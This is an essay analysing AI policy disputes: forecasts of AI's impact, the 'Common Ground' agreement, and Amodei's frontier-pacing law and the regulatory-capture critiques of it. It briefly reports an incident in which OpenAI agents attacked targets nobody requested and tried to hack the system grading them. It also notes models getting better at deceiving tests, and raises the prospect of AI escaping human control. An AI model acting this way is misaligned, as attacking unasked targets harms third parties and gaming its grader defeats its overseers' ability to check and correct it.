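The advice for Futurama would be dangerous in Paperclipalypse. In Futurama, Aaronson and Barak want regulation to spread access to AI more than to restrict it. They would treat AI a little like a new drug, which has to pass trials before mass use, and a little like cryptography, which ordinary citizens should be free to use even though criminals can use it too. Most of the effort against criminals and hostile states would go into defence, such as using AI to make computer systems harder to attack. But in Paperclipalypse, if anyone with a few billion dollars could build an AI that kills everyone, each new developer would add to the danger.

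Aaronson and Barak thought ordinary rules could delay such a disaster by a few years at most, and suggested this was a reason to concentrate on the other worlds. But a few years could matter a lot. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Aaronson and Barak's advice for AI-Fizzle also seems too relaxed, because AI that is nowhere near transformative can still do harm, as when face-matching software led Detroit police to wrongly arrest Robert Williams.

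The case for some policies, such as better employment statistics, depends mainly on how large AI's impact will be. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson runs a dashboard that follows 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations almost in real time. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, it shows employment shrinking by more than 4% a year among 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI, while the labour market as a whole looks calm. Researchers have at least five ways of measuring exposure, and these differ most for the jobs that people worry about most, such as telemarketing and tax preparation. Someone who looks forward to the end of work needs such figures as much as someone who dreads it. If AI changes very little, ordinary statistics are probably good enough.

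Other policies depend mainly on whether a use of AI does more good than harm. A government deciding whether to ban apps that "undress" people in photos has to weigh the harm to victims against any good the apps do, but it doesn't need to know whether AI will transform the economy.

The case for pausing the training of the most advanced models depends on both disagreements. A pause would achieve little if AI were about to stop improving anyway, and it would delay cures for diseases if AI were going to be powerful and safe. It is therefore justified only if there is a substantial chance that AI will soon be very powerful and a substantial chance that the result will be bad.

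### Where two rival forecasts agree

Despite their public argument about AI's impact, Narayanan and Kapoor joined three *AI 2027* authors in November 2025 to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. At a workshop that July, members of both teams had spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then brought the group together and wrote the article's first draft.

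The article lists eleven points of agreement. The first five are about the future, and most of them refer to "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do almost everything the best people can do, including learning and working independently, but faster and more cheaply.

| Shared forecast | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Until strong AGI arrives, AI will be a normal technology. It will spread gradually, speed up research only moderately, and be unable to work alone for long. | Right so far about the economy, doubtful about research |
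| 2. Strong AGI within the next decade would not be a normal technology. | Untested |
| 3. AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. | On course |
| 4. Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029. Even then, AI may fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight, and it won't discover new science independently. | Doubtful about new science, otherwise still open |
| 5. AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet. | Too early to judge |

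The forecast about science has proved least accurate. It was expected to hold in early 2029, but by October 2026 an Anthropic model had produced the proof that refuted two standard assumptions in computer science. At the end of November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had also found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the attack would take an impractical amount of computing power, but that it alarmed cryptographers enough to form an emergency review group.

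One could defend the forecast by denying that mathematics is science, or by stressing the word "independently", but a narrower version of it has better evidence. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents attempted open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers clearly rejected their papers.

The first forecast also looks somewhat doubtful. It was that when AI automated one part of AI research, another part would hold it back, so overall progress would speed up but "not dramatically so". METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before is hard to reconcile with this forecast, although the estimate rests largely on benchmark scores. The forecast of gradual spread still fits the modest productivity figures.

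The other six points are about policy:

- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not rely on alignment as the last line of defence.
- Nobody should give today's AI independent control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Developers should be open about their safety measures, independent auditors should check their systems, and the law should protect whistleblowers.
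- Governments should employ people who understand AI well enough to follow its progress.
- It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy.
- Rapid, secret improvement in AI's abilities would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

Most of these policies make sense under either forecast. An independent audit might reveal a serious danger in time to act on it, and would waste little money if AI turned out to be ordinary. Even the spread of AI appeals to both sides, because people learn its weaknesses by using it and defenders can use it against attackers.

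The two teams disagreed about how strong AGI might arise. Narayanan and Kapoor think that no company can build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long contact with the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The three *AI 2027* authors expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research, and their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. They also thought that without alignment, every other way of controlling AI would eventually fail as AI became superhuman, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in those other methods. None of the eleven points would limit how fast companies develop AI, which people have argued about most in autumn 2026.

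### What can a joint statement leave out?

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement called *We Must Act Now*. A few days later, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that the number of signatories was approaching 2,000. The signatories warn that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years. They say this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with large-scale job losses as well as major gains in living standards. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study this possible transformation and start building the institutions to steer it.

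The signatories of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) disagree about a great deal. Korinek, whose model with Suh gives growth of about 18% a year, is listed as one of its four organisers. Acemoglu, whose estimate is among the lowest, signed it. Bengio and LeCun also signed, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking the economy*, which gives the statement's length as only 88 words.

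Because the statement uses the word "may", someone who gives radically more powerful AI a 5% chance and someone who gives it 95% can both sign. The statement also names risks and gains without weighing them, so it leaves the net effect open.

Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson, another of the organisers, both want AI to help workers instead of replacing them, although Brynjolfsson has said that many of Acemoglu's productivity projections puzzle him. Lichtenberg reports that Acemoglu has also become more worried about near-term disruption. They agree enough to call jointly for preparation, but probably not enough to settle on a budget, because a retraining programme for an economy in which AI affects 5% of tasks would be far too small for one in which machines can do all work within 20 years.

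Calls to restrict superintelligence have brought together even less likely allies. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing it until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Bengio and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, both signed. The statement's introduction listed concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to human extinction, and signatories did not have to say which ones they shared.

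People also have different reasons for wanting AI development to go more slowly. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, argues for it with the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Someone persuaded by this wants to go slowly now so that AI gets further sooner, while many safety researchers want powerful AI to arrive later. Both could support the same law this year, then disagree about it once it was clear whether the law was speeding up or delaying powerful AI.

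### What does capability news do to alliances?

Amodei, for example, joined an alliance because of news about AI capabilities. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause "made little sense", because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. The first reason is about capability and the second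 is partly about alignment, so he had grounds to raise both P(T) and P(bad given T).

The Trump administration's position has been slower to change. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* connects this with a belief, then common among Trump's officials, that people were greatly exaggerating what AI could do. Opposition to regulation that rests on this belief should weaken as models improve. In September 2026 the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that left them to police themselves. But Vance had also suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their competitors, and improvements in AI give no reason to drop that suspicion.

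The two teams behind the *Common Ground* article now disagree more about some policies. Kapoor and colleagues want to make "resilience", society's ability to withstand AI's dangers, central to policy. They accept that slowing change can give society valuable time, but they criticise people who treat slower AI progress as the main way to keep society safe. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

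Narayanan and Lifland still agree that companies shouldn't let AI build its own successors without human involvement. Narayanan wrote in September that he saw no sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. Even if AI could do every task that people can clearly specify, he expects people to be needed for the work between those tasks. He thinks this bottleneck is essential for staying in control. Fully automated self-improvement could remove it, so he considers such self-improvement a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a developer uses. Lifland supports limits on self-improvement mainly because they would delay dangerous AI. Neither reason depends on the other person's forecast, which probably explains why the agreement has lasted through a year of surprising results.

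### The dispute over Amodei's plan

On 30 November 2026 Amodei outlined a law for "frontier" AI companies, the ones that build the most advanced models. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
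2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release, or even training, that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with roughly the same access as employees.
4. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

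In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". To keep China from catching up, he would combine the law with stricter controls on chips and better security for American models. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait and postponed the training of its next model from November to January.

Some opponents of pacing object on capability grounds, because they doubt that AI is powerful enough to need slowing down. LeCun made this argument in October.

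Other critics accept Amodei's view of AI's power but think he underestimates the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports much of the plan but expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful companies can make the risks very small. These objections are about P(bad given T), and so about net effect.

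Lifland's team also estimated how much time the waiting periods would gain. The team generously assumed that the 60- to 90-day wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every improvement in a model.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days, if kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

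Anthropic's postponed training run would delay dangerous capabilities by an estimated two or three days only, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. These estimates are medians from very wide ranges, and come from a model in which automated research leads to rapid progress. If Narayanan is right, there may be no such sudden acceleration to delay, though waiting could still be useful if it gave people time to check the new AI model.

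Other objections concern regulation itself. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks why the government would judge safety better than the people who build AI. It quotes Amodei's warning that more intelligent models are better at deceiving tests, and points out that aviation and drug regulators have decades of experience with crashes and side effects. Lifland agrees that the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid disputed decisions, but he would still let the government block models because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's safety against their own plans. Lifland and the article largely agree on the facts about testing but disagree about whom to trust when tests are poor.

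### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", which happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. On side effects, he argues that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs that large companies can absorb but start-ups can't. If they cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.04% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but two thirds of the revenue of one that earns $30 million.

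Sacks is right about the arithmetic, but Amodei's proposal applies to frontier models, and a start-up that can afford to train one can probably afford the paperwork. Sacks's concern about the many small, customised models that businesses use would apply only if lawmakers widened the definition. They might do so, because safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify, as VandeHei and Allen point out.

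Other parts of the plan are odd choices for a company seeking protection. Amodei wants states to keep the power to pass stricter laws than the federal one in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. When Sacks made a similar charge in August, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", according to Fortune (2026).

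Slowing every frontier company could still benefit the leader. If each company had to wait 90 days after its own latest advance, the leader might stay ahead more easily. If only models more capable than anything already in use had to wait, the leader would lose time while its rivals caught up. Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" could describe either rule, so much of the argument over regulatory capture depends on how lawmakers would word the requirement.

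A simpler accusation concerns motives. In September, Sacks described the panic about AI as a political ploy and suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, is more generous. He allows that the wish to slow down may be sincere, but notes that a slowdown would also be strategically useful to the leading companies.

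Some people who want regulation also distrust Amodei. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's admission that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition. In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. He also argues that bank inspectors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, while Amodei's September plan offered monitoring without such penalties. The November plan partly addresses this objection, since it would let the government block a model.

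A selfish person can propose a good law, so accusing someone of bad motives can't show that their plan is bad. The accusation does give people a reason to check whatever the proposer asks them to take on trust. But outsiders can't check much of the evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and that speedup was one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down.

### A test for policy arguments

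Readers can often find out what a policy argument depends on by asking whether the speaker would still hold their view if AI proved much stronger or much weaker than they expect.

Amodei saw little point in slowing down when models were weaker, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. LeCun's objection to pacing would no longer hold if AI became smart enough to escape human control. Karpf's demand for real penalties doesn't depend on how capable AI is, because inspectors without enforcement powers are of little use whether a product is dangerous or just bad.

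Sacks's argument is harder to classify as a disagreement with Amodei about regulation or about AI. An audit costs the same however powerful AI becomes, but it might prevent more damage as AI becomes more powerful. If a new model could shut down a country's electricity supply, testing it first would be worth losing a few start-ups. Sacks could fairly reply that if AI stays at about its present level, losing the start-ups would be worse than skipping the audits. To find out where the two disagree, one would have to ask Sacks whether he would support audits if a model could cause that much damage, and Amodei whether he would support them if AI stayed at about its present level.

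A view can reasonably depend on how capable AI is, but it then needs a forecast to support it, and the person who holds it should say what would change their mind. Narayanan did this in July in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), which defends the idea of AI as a normal technology "unless and until" there is a sudden break with past progress, for example through self-improvement.

Lawmakers can write such conditions into a policy. Amodei suggests that a qualified agency should be able to make the waiting period much longer than 90 days. A capability sceptic could reasonably ask that the agency also be able to shorten it if progress stalls.
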